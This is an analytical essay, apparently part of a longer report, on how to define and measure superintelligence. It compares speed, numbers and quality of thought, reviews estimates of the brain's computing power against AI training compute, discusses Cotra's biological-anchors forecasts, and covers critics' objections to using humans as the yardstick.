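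The fast scientist might also lack the necessary idea, since it has more time to think than an ordinary scientist but not better ideas. Its lead therefore depends on how the two are compared. If each has one day by the clock, the fast scientist wins at almost any task that doesn't involve waiting, but if each has 27 years of thinking time, they tie.

In principle, enough speed can replace talent, because a patient person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, including one much cleverer than the person. But even 10,000 times normal speed would be far too slow in practice. Suppose the program needs a trillion arithmetic steps for each word it writes, which is plausible for a large language model. A person who normally takes ten seconds over each step would manage 1,000 steps a second at that speed, and would finish the first word after about 32 years. The person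 would also need to have the program already, and wouldn't have to understand what the program wrote.

### Companies, markets and the scientific community

People who say that superintelligence arrived long ago are often thinking of organisations. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations, counting their computers as well as their staff, are intelligent because they have preferences and are powerful at pursuing them. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepts that Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could.

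The argument also applies to people who have never met but are connected by a market. In his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read observed that no single person knows how to make an ordinary pencil, since the work involves loggers, miners, chemists and many others. Prices coordinate them without a central plan. If intelligence is the ability to produce goods and services, a market is much more intelligent than its participants would be without it.

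The scientific community perhaps has the best claim to being superintelligent already. It produced quantum mechanics, vaccines and computers, and it preserves results long after their discoverers die. No individual could reproduce more than a small part of that work.

The usual reply is that organisations excel only at work that can be split into parts for people to do at the same time. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* gives smartphone design as an example, and points out that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Some steps have to wait for others, and adding people doesn't make any one person think faster.

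Yudkowsky thinks strategy is also hard to divide among people, because a company's plan has to fit together as a whole. He argues that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. *The UFAI among us*, which describes corporations as AIs with people as components, suggests one reason is that corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. An engineer may know that a product will fail while the board deciding its future does not.

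Markets don't have a board, and prices can respond to news within seconds. But a market can't help answer a question until somebody in it does the thinking, and it can write a proof or comfort a patient only through a paid person or machine. The claim that markets are superintelligent also relies on an easy comparison, between organised people and the same people unorganised. That comparison shows that organisation is valuable, but not that the market is a mind.

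It is harder to tell whether science gets smarter as it grows. In a comment under Grace's guide, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, according to four lists he had used. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about the same factor, which would leave the total amount of important work unchanged. He blamed the way science is organised, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues publish.

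Another commenter, who worked on graphene, argued instead that science needs more people because the remaining problems are harder. Many laboratories could do his field's first experiments, but within a few years a publishable one required stacks of flawless sheets and precisely placed wires. He also doubted that science could keep up today's rate of progress if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, and he seems to be right. Goetz had not published his data, and lists of great discoveries tend to include a similar number from each period, however much work was done in it. Still, both explanations imply that a thousand times as many scientists don't make a thousand times as many great discoveries.

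### Kasparov against the World

Chess allows a more direct test of numbers, because a crowd can play one person and the result is clear. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played Kasparov as "the World" in an internet game that ran from June to October 1999. Kasparov played White, and the two sides had two days in total for each pair of moves.

Microsoft hosted the game and wanted to avoid a rout like the one in 1996, when Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd. It recruited four young players to recommend moves and opened a discussion forum. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, combined everyone's suggestions and refutations into a single branching analysis. Russian grandmasters sent her ideas, and voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. The World's tenth move had never occurred in a recorded game. Kasparov later called the game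 the greatest in chess history.

He won after 62 moves. Computer analysis later showed that the World could still have drawn at move 54 but played a losing move. Organisation had clearly made the crowd play far better than most of its members could, but not better than the best individual.

The game wasn't a clean comparison between one brain and many. Kasparov consulted two advisers and read the World team's forum during play, so he knew what his opponents were planning. The World team used chess programs, though the programs of 1999 gave poor advice in the final stage.

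Crowds have done a little better since. In 2025 more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, to a draw over six and a half weeks, according to Michigan Public (2025). TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* quotes him as saying that the World had played "very, very sound chess" without taking the most enterprising options. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports three earlier games. Carlsen drew with an online crowd when he was 11 and beat his home country in 2014, and the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024.

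Including the games of 1996 and 1999, the crowds lost four, drew two and won none. The 2025 draw is also hard to interpret, because any participant with a phone had access to an engine stronger than Carlsen. A crowd can divide some of the work of choosing a move, since different people can examine different continuations, but someone then has to compare them all. If the crowd let its strongest member play instead, it would do about as well as that person. Yudkowsky thinks a large company playing Go in 2010 would likewise have done about as well as its best player.

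### Chimpanzees and quality

More workers or more time can help with a problem only if some worker is able to do its parts. A thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years would fail to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and so would a million chimpanzees. The proof divides into short steps, but no chimpanzee can do even one of them or understand the question.

Bostrom explained quality superintelligence by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. Such a system would do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it were no faster or better at the things they can do. He also compared people who have a particular cognitive capacity with people who lack it. Someone with severe face blindness, for example, may fail to recognise a friend's face however long they look at it.

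The chimpanzee comparison is weakened by the fact that people owe much of their advantage to their numbers. Through language and writing, they inherit thousands of years of other people's discoveries. A person who grew up alone on an island wouldn't prove anything about primes either. Attempts to raise chimpanzees among people partly answer this objection. Washoe, a chimpanzee who lived with two psychologists and their assistants from 1966, learned more than a hundred signs, but a child with the same opportunities would have learned thousands of words and gone on to arithmetic. Access to human culture didn't close the gap, so some of it must lie in the individual mind.

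It doesn't follow that a similar gap exists above humans. Language and mathematics may be such general tools that people can understand anything, given enough time and good enough explanations. Or there may be ideas as far beyond people as prime numbers were beyond Washoe. People can't easily tell which is true, because they couldn't give an example of an idea they were unable to have.

### Why quality is the hardest form to measure

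We can measure speed and count numbers, but quality of thought has no unit. Grace notes that it isn't obvious how to multiply it by a particular factor. IQ scores don't help, because they rank people against one another, so a score of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100. Exams don't help much either. The people who set them usually know the answers, so a perfect score shows only that the machine can do what some person already could.

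A harder test would use problems that nobody has solved. The examiners might then be unable to mark the answers, except where checking is much easier than solving, as with factoring a large number, where anyone can multiply the factors together. But a machine may find the factors by quickly trying a great many possibilities, which would show superior speed rather than superior quality of thought.

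To tell whether a machine is superior in quality or only in speed or numbers, we have to find out whether people would have succeeded with more time or more helpers. If each person working on a problem has an independent chance *q* of solving it, the chance that at least one of *N* people succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is one in a thousand, 5,000 people have a more than 99 per cent chance. If *q* is zero, no number of people is enough, and a machine that solves the problem is better in quality.

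If each person's chance of success, *q*, is small, it is hard to distinguish from zero. If 10,000 people try and all fail, *q* could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and at least one person in a group of 100,000 would then almost certainly succeed. The estimate is even less certain because people trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent.

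The same difficulty affects AISafety.info's best example, that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can test it. Einstein took about eight years and needed help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, so time and numbers also contributed to his success.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* offers a different test. An agent is "efficient" relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors and can't think of a better strategy for achieving its goals. A forecaster who always overestimates the chance of rain fails, because you can correct her forecasts. So does a company whose employees know a better plan than the one it is following. An agent that passed relative to all of humanity, in every domain, would almost certainly be superintelligent.

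The test has the advantage that nobody has to understand how the agent thinks. But it is stricter than most definitions of superintelligence, since one predictable bias would disqualify a mind far ahead of people in everything else. It also doesn't separate quality of thought from speed, since a modern chess engine passes it at chess largely by examining millions of positions a second.

### Consequences for definitions

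Bostrom's speed superintelligence has to do everything that a typical human mind can do, but faster. If speed at a single task were enough, a calculator would qualify. Anyone who argues from speed, as Noah Smith does when he cites speed and memory, therefore also has to show that the machine has this breadth.

A definition that accepted superiority by numbers would count large companies and the scientific community as superintelligent, at least when compared with one person on tasks that are easy to divide. Bostrom avoided this by reserving the term for systems far beyond the human groups of the early 21st century. The date matters, because today's scientific community might well qualify if measured against the groups of 1700.

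A definition based on quality of thought needs a test that gives people ample time and many colleagues. The imaginary contest in *From AGI to ASI* comes close, since it gives 20,000 experts ten years and the machine at most one. But a machine with only one expert's talent could still put in the same 200,000 person-years in one year by running 200,000 times faster than a person.

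## The human brain as a unit of measurement

A contest scored in person-years treats thinking as an amount of work. Some writers use the brain as the unit instead, so that a machine can be "at human-brain level" or "10,000 times smarter" than a person. Bostrom didn't need such a unit when he wrote about the best human brains, because he was comparing what minds can do. Comparing a machine with a brain literally requires a number for the brain, and people have been proposing numbers since at least the 1950s.

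"Human-brain level" could mean that a machine does as many operations a second as a brain, has as many connections, is a working copy of one, or behaves as a person does. A machine can match a brain in one of these ways without matching it in the others. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 arithmetic operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain, but without the right software it could do none of a person's work. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith (2020) reported in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. A machine also doesn't have to copy a brain to behave as a person does, since a calculator and a schoolchild can get the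 same sums right by different means. And a perfect copy of an ordinary person's brain, running at ordinary speed, would be at human-brain level in all four senses without being superintelligent.

### From a retina to a whole brain

Most estimates of the brain's computing power start from a part that scientists understand fairly well and scale up. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second.

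The last step is the weakest. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of size would give 10^12. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that an earlier calculation using neurons gave 10^13, presumably from different counts. The retina may also be a poor sample because, unlike most of the brain, it does one well-understood job.

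The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil mostly counted connections. In 1999 he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2005 he added estimates like Moravec's. One began with a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10^15 for the whole brain. He allowed up to 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's personality.

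Joseph Carlsmith reviewed these figures and many others for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. His preferred method counts the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send one another across junctions called synapses. A brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. If reproducing the effect of each spike takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent.

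Under Landauer's principle, a rule in physics, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does, but he doubted that any single number is "equivalent" to a brain. He compared the problem to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge across the same river, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to. Simulating the brain itself is a different project, and the computing it needs depends on how much detail the simulation has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 FLOP/s for a simplified network to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules.

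Nobody knows how much of that detail matters. Besides spikes, neurons release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, and cells once thought to do only maintenance may help process information. Better recordings may not settle the question. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a simple microprocessor whose design was known and whose every signal they could observe. The methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

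### Thirty years of thinking, in FLOP

Even so, the estimates allow a simple comparison between a person's upbringing and a model's training. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, or roughly 10^9, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. Developers rarely publish the equivalent figure for their models. Where it can, the research institute Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware used and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and its training data. The table divides three of Epoch's estimates by a thirty-year "lifetime", calculated at the middle and both ends of Carlsmith's range.

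| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^13 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,100 | 21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6,400 | 64 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, passes the mark even at the top of the range. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026, though later models may have used more compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,500 lifetimes on the middle estimate. The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague, but even a fivefold error would be small next to the 10,000-fold spread in the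 estimates for the brain.

By December 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). On the middle estimate, that is more than 400 human lifetimes of computation a month.

### Why passing the mark proves little

The amount of computation used to train a model does not establish what the model can do. If a lifetime of brain computation were enough for human-level ability, GPT-4 should have had it in 2023. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, GPT-3's training used ten lifetimes of brain computation, so it should have had human-level ability in 2020, but almost nobody thought it did. A computer could also perform 10^24 operations multiplying random numbers and learn nothing.

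How capable a model becomes with a given amount of training compute depends heavily on the algorithm. The blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites an estimate that training became about three times as efficient each year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, reaching a given level of capability took about 240 times fewer FLOP at the end of the period than at the start. Algorithms also differ between companies at any one time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that Grok 4's unusually large training run did not make it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked some of its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

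People and models also learn from very different amounts of data. Someone who read four words a second for every waking hour of thirty years would read about 2.5 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, more than 4,000 times as much text. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, trained on about 5 million games, whereas a person who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000. People seem to learn much more from each example. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because a child also has years of sight, sound and touch, and can act on the world to see what happens.

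Evolution shaped the structure of the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and it is hard to decide whether that counts as part of the brain's training. If it does, the human benchmark for training compute rises from 10^24 FLOP to something like 10^41, and every AI system falls short of it by a factor of more than 10^14.

### Synapses and parameters

Other comparisons count connections, using a rough analogy between a language model's parameters and the brain's synapses. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them set how strongly one part of the network affects another. A synapse also has a strength that changes with experience. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and a brain has at least 10^14 synapses, or about 250 times as many. If the true number is 10^15, the ratio is about 2,500.

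So the same model is far below human-brain level by connections but, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, 38 times above it by lifetime computation. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. Llama has far fewer connections than a brain, but its developers trained it on far more text than a person reads.

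Treating one synapse as equivalent to one parameter is also a guess. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed after training, whereas a synapse changes over periods from a fraction of a second to years, and its effect can depend on which of its neighbours are active. Kurzweil's high estimate allowed a thousand calculations each time a spike crossed a synapse. On the other hand, a language model may use a parameter thousands of times a second, while a typical synapse might carry one spike a second.

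Even with a correct conversion rate between brains and neural networks, a count of parts wouldn't measure ability. Moravec describes learning as partly the loss of neurons as skills develop, so a person can have fewer neurons and know more. A student's first neural network is likely to have more connections than the worm's roughly 7,000, but it can't find food or avoid danger as the worm can.

### Masayoshi Son's 10,000

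Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, defines artificial superintelligence as a multiple of human intelligence. In June 2024 he said that it would be 10,000 times smarter than a human and that he was born to create it, according to Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*. AI News (2024) reported that he expected it by 2035, and that he expected AGI to come first, at the level of a human "genius" and perhaps ten times as capable as an average person. Son linked the larger multiple to a change in how people live. Robson (2024), in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, quotes him as arguing that if machines were not massively smarter than people, "we don't need to change the way of living".

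He didn't give a unit, and his earlier forecasts don't supply a usable one. In October 2023 he predicted that AI would be ten times as intelligent as people by 2030 (Fortune, 2023). *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that he expected a computer with 1,000 times the IQ of an average person within thirty years. The average IQ is set at 100, so this would be an IQ of 100,000. But IQ only ranks people against one another, and fewer than one person in 70 billion would score 200, so nobody could calibrate a test that went higher.

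A literal reading in terms of the brain gives wildly different answers depending on what one counts:

| What is 10,000 times a brain's | Amount required, on middle or low estimates | Position of AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^19 FLOP/s | Far exceeded; the largest known data centre does roughly 7 × 10^20 |
| Operations in a thirty-year lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | Grok 4's training used a twentieth of this |
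| Connections | 10^18 | Llama 3.1 405B has about one 2.5-millionth of this |

The first row is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as one brain on Carlsmith's middle estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s. By this measure, Son's superintelligence would need only 10,000, and clusters of that size existed before he gave his speech. He can't have been using this measure, since he was predicting something eleven years away.

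Elo ratings in chess are another possible unit. A player with a 1,600-point lead is expected to score 10,000 points for every point the opponent scores, so one could call that player 10,000 times better. A lead of about that size separates Carlsen from an ordinary club player, so a multiple this large can occur between two human brains.

Speed is the most workable reading of Son's "10,000 times smarter". Testers could ask whether a machine does every task of a typical professional at least as well in one ten-thousandth of the time. A three-hour job would then take about a second. The test would be very hard to pass, because many jobs involve waiting. It would also define only a speed superintelligence, and "smarter" is an odd word for that. Without a unit, a list of tasks and a person to compare with, Son's number is as hard to test as Chalmers's comparison with a mouse.

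### Brains as forecasting tools

Estimates of the brain's computing power are too vague to show that superintelligence has arrived, but they can still help forecast roughly when machines might become capable of human work. When computing power grows fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold uncertainty about the brain amounts to less than six years of growth. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes a modest case for such forecasts in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of them but still finds the method useful.

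*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. The forecast did well, since by 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do around 10^14 FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure for the brain. He expected ability to come later, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines of that power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

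Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most elaborate attempt in 2020. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. A system could have that effect without being a superintelligence. Nobody knew how much training such a system would need, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary of her work.

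| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
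| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Her lifetime anchor is about 10,000 times the 10^24 from the simple calculation, largely because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would spend. Her median date was 2052, with about an 8 per cent chance before 2030.

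Cotra warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the specific numbers were "very much in flux", and in 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. Alexander thinks the original date is no longer plausible. He is comparing it with newer forecasts, because the date itself can't be tested until transformative AI arrives or the 2050s pass. The inputs are easier to check. Cotra expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to figures Alexander cites, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the first rate gives a 600-fold increase and the second 140,000-fold.

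Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by roughly 30 per cent a year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said she had researched this part least. The anchors drew much of the ridicule but mattered far less than the growth rate. According to Alexander, dropping all of them except the one for a human brain with feedback after hours or days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. Tom Davidson's revised version of the model, published in 2023, had a median of 2043. Using the measured growth rates in it brings the median forward to 2030.

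## Objections to using humans as the yardstick

Comparing a machine with a person avoids the guesswork about synapses, because testers can watch both do the same task. Critics object to this comparison too. Some of their objections, if correct, would undermine every definition that mentions humans, while others would only require a more careful description of the comparison.

### Intelligence has no single scale

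The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He reasoned that ranking minds requires a single scale, but intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each with its own scale, so on his view nothing can rank above humans in overall intelligence.

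Kelly's best evidence comes from animals. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter applied the same argument to current AI in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity had begun. They wrote that the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute", because there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

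The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. Every major-league center fielder runs, throws and hits better than Felten, so they are all better center fielders than he is, no matter how much each skill counts.

The same holds for any number of skills. The machine scores *m*ᵢ on skill *i*, and the person scores *h*ᵢ. Each skill has a weight *w*ᵢ for its importance, and the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The machine's overall lead is the sum of *w*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ). If the machine is ahead on every skill, every term is positive, so it leads under any weighting.

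Suppose a machine scores 9 on one skill and 3 on another, while a person scores 5 on both. If the first skill has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the machine's total is 3 + 6*w* and the person's is always 5, so the machine ranks higher only if *w* is more than a third. An evaluator who gives the first skill a quarter of the weight will rank the person higher, by 5 to 4.5, while one who gives it half will rank the machine higher, by 6 to 5. The two evaluators agree on every score, so further testing would not settle their disagreement.

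Even the one-third figure depends on how the skills are marked. If the examiners compressed the scale for the first skill so that a 9 became a 7, that skill would need more than half the weight for the machine to come out ahead, even though nobody's rank had changed. A machine that led on every skill would still come out ahead after any such change.

Such a lead is hard to achieve when there are many skills. A machine with a 99 per cent chance of leading on each of 100 independent skills would have only a 37 per cent chance of leading on all of them. People's skills aren't independent, as someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*, though *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to that work. We can't assume that the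 pattern carries over to machines, since current systems are jagged, meaning that they are much better at some tasks than at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that, for this reason, neither failing at an obvious task nor excelling on an IQ test settles whether a system has general intelligence.

Kelly's objection is serious for Chalmers's ranking of whole minds and for Son's "10,000 times smarter". It is much weaker against definitions that count domains, such as Bostrom's, because they don't need a total score. But they do need a list of domains, and a reader of Felten's post pointed out that we know the skills of a center fielder much better than we know the components of intelligence.

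Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people, because engineers can't optimise a machine for every purpose at once. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. He may be right, but his prediction assumes that "smarter than humans" means something. And as Felten put it, a machine "only needs to outperform us", not be the best possible at each task.

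### "Human" could mean almost anyone

Nobody can check the claim that a machine has "surpassed humans" without knowing which people it was compared with and what tools they could use. The invented system above met or failed the Sanders–Casar definition depending only on which people were chosen.

Published definitions of AGI differ on which humans to compare the machine with. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several. One uses a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's charter uses "humans" without specifying which, and compares performance on most economically valuable work. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to using an individual at all, because they think it misses something essential about human intelligence.

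Ordinary comparisons have the same problem, and people solve it by being specific. A horse galloping at 40 kilometres an hour is faster than nearly everyone on foot, but slower than Usain Bolt was at his peak and much slower than a track cyclist. We can still compare horses and people for speed if we say which person we mean and whether they are running or cycling.

Deciding which tools to allow is harder for thinking than for running, because thinking has no obvious natural state. Allowing paper but not a calculator is arbitrary, and so is allowing a calculator but not a search engine. Testers can give both sides the same tools, which is better for comparing minds, or let each side use its usual tools, which is better for predicting who will get the work. If people's usual tools include the AI system being tested, the comparison measures only what people add to it. Genewein and colleagues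 avoided this problem with their 2010 cut-off.

Recruitment is a more practical difficulty. Testers can recruit typical adults cheaply, but experts are expensive, and the best person in the world may not agree to take part. Testers may be tempted to use whoever is available and call the result "human performance".

### Humans are not general either

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, we feel general only because we can't see what we are missing.

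Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and planning, but left them poor at chess, which was never important to survival. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better. If humans are only one kind of specialist, a machine that matches them at everything isn't general, and there is no good reason to make them the standard.

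François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, wrote in 2019 that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Even so, he thinks researchers should measure AI progress against it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought chess supported his side, because people evolved to hunt and gather yet invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747. Musk agreed with him.

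Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. A calculation supports this. Fifty yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 2^50 ways, or about 1.1 × 10^15, so there are about 2^(1.1 × 10^15) possible rules that give a yes or no answer for every combination. A brain that stored 10^15 bits could be in at most 2^(10^15) states, far too few to have one for each rule.

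This shows that people aren't universal, but Hassabis hadn't claimed that they were. Almost all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, and a computer with the same amount of memory couldn't hold them either. Hassabis's argument has a different weakness. A person with unlimited time and memory, working through a program with pencil and paper, is as general as any machine could be, but what matters in practice is how much people can learn in a lifetime. The two men mostly disagree about how impressive that is.

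It is still meaningful to say that a machine beats people across the human range, even if that range is narrow. But the objection does show that the human yardstick can't measure how good a machine is at tasks people can't do at all. If the task is to navigate by echolocation as a bat does, for example, any success is superhuman, however good or bad the machine is.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. The measure is how quickly it learns new skills, rather than how many it already has. The researchers expect specialised systems to do best, and see no reason why the same AI should both predict how proteins fold and do the laundry.

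The proposal covers bats' skills as well as ours, but it still compares the machine with humans and doesn't specify whether the machine has to exceed a typical person or the best one. It also leaves open what makes a task useful. The definition concerns what a system could learn, so a system might qualify before it was any good at medicine or law.

LeCun's premise that humans are specialists can also support an easier standard. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that if human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields, a collection of millions of specialised modules should count as general intelligence too. A critic who accepts the premise would need another reason to exclude such a collection.

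### Human tests and machine scores

When a person passes a medical exam, we can reasonably infer abilities the exam didn't test. People who know that much medicine can usually also talk to a patient and notice when a result looks wrong. A machine might pass without being able to do either, in which case comparing its score with a person's would be misleading.

Psychologists study this problem as construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the idea comes from attempts to test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Reasoning can't be observed directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two basic checks. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should also tend to do well on another, and scores on the two should be more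 closely related to each other than to scores on a test of something else.

Comparing people with machines also requires measurement invariance, meaning that each question measures the same thing in both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, treats this as necessary for any valid comparison between populations.

Personality and values questionnaires designed for people work badly on language models. They often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about measuring the cultural values of language models, reports correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for people's answers to the two kinds of statement. For language models the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree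 with its opposite too. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in people's answers and 81 to 90 per cent in the models'. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which rewording the questions could give the same model an effectively opposite personality.

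Tests of ability are easier to defend, because a correct proof is correct whoever wrote it. But it is hard to generalise from the score. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) cites medical research in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing from the question. If a model can answer without the information that a doctor would need, its score isn't evidence that it can use that information.

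Some critics go much further. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores are no evidence that a system has what general intelligence needs, because the available benchmarks don't test for all of it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible and that recent audits seriously undermine the benchmark evidence. But a flawed benchmark can't show that a system lacks an ability, let alone that no machine could ever have it.

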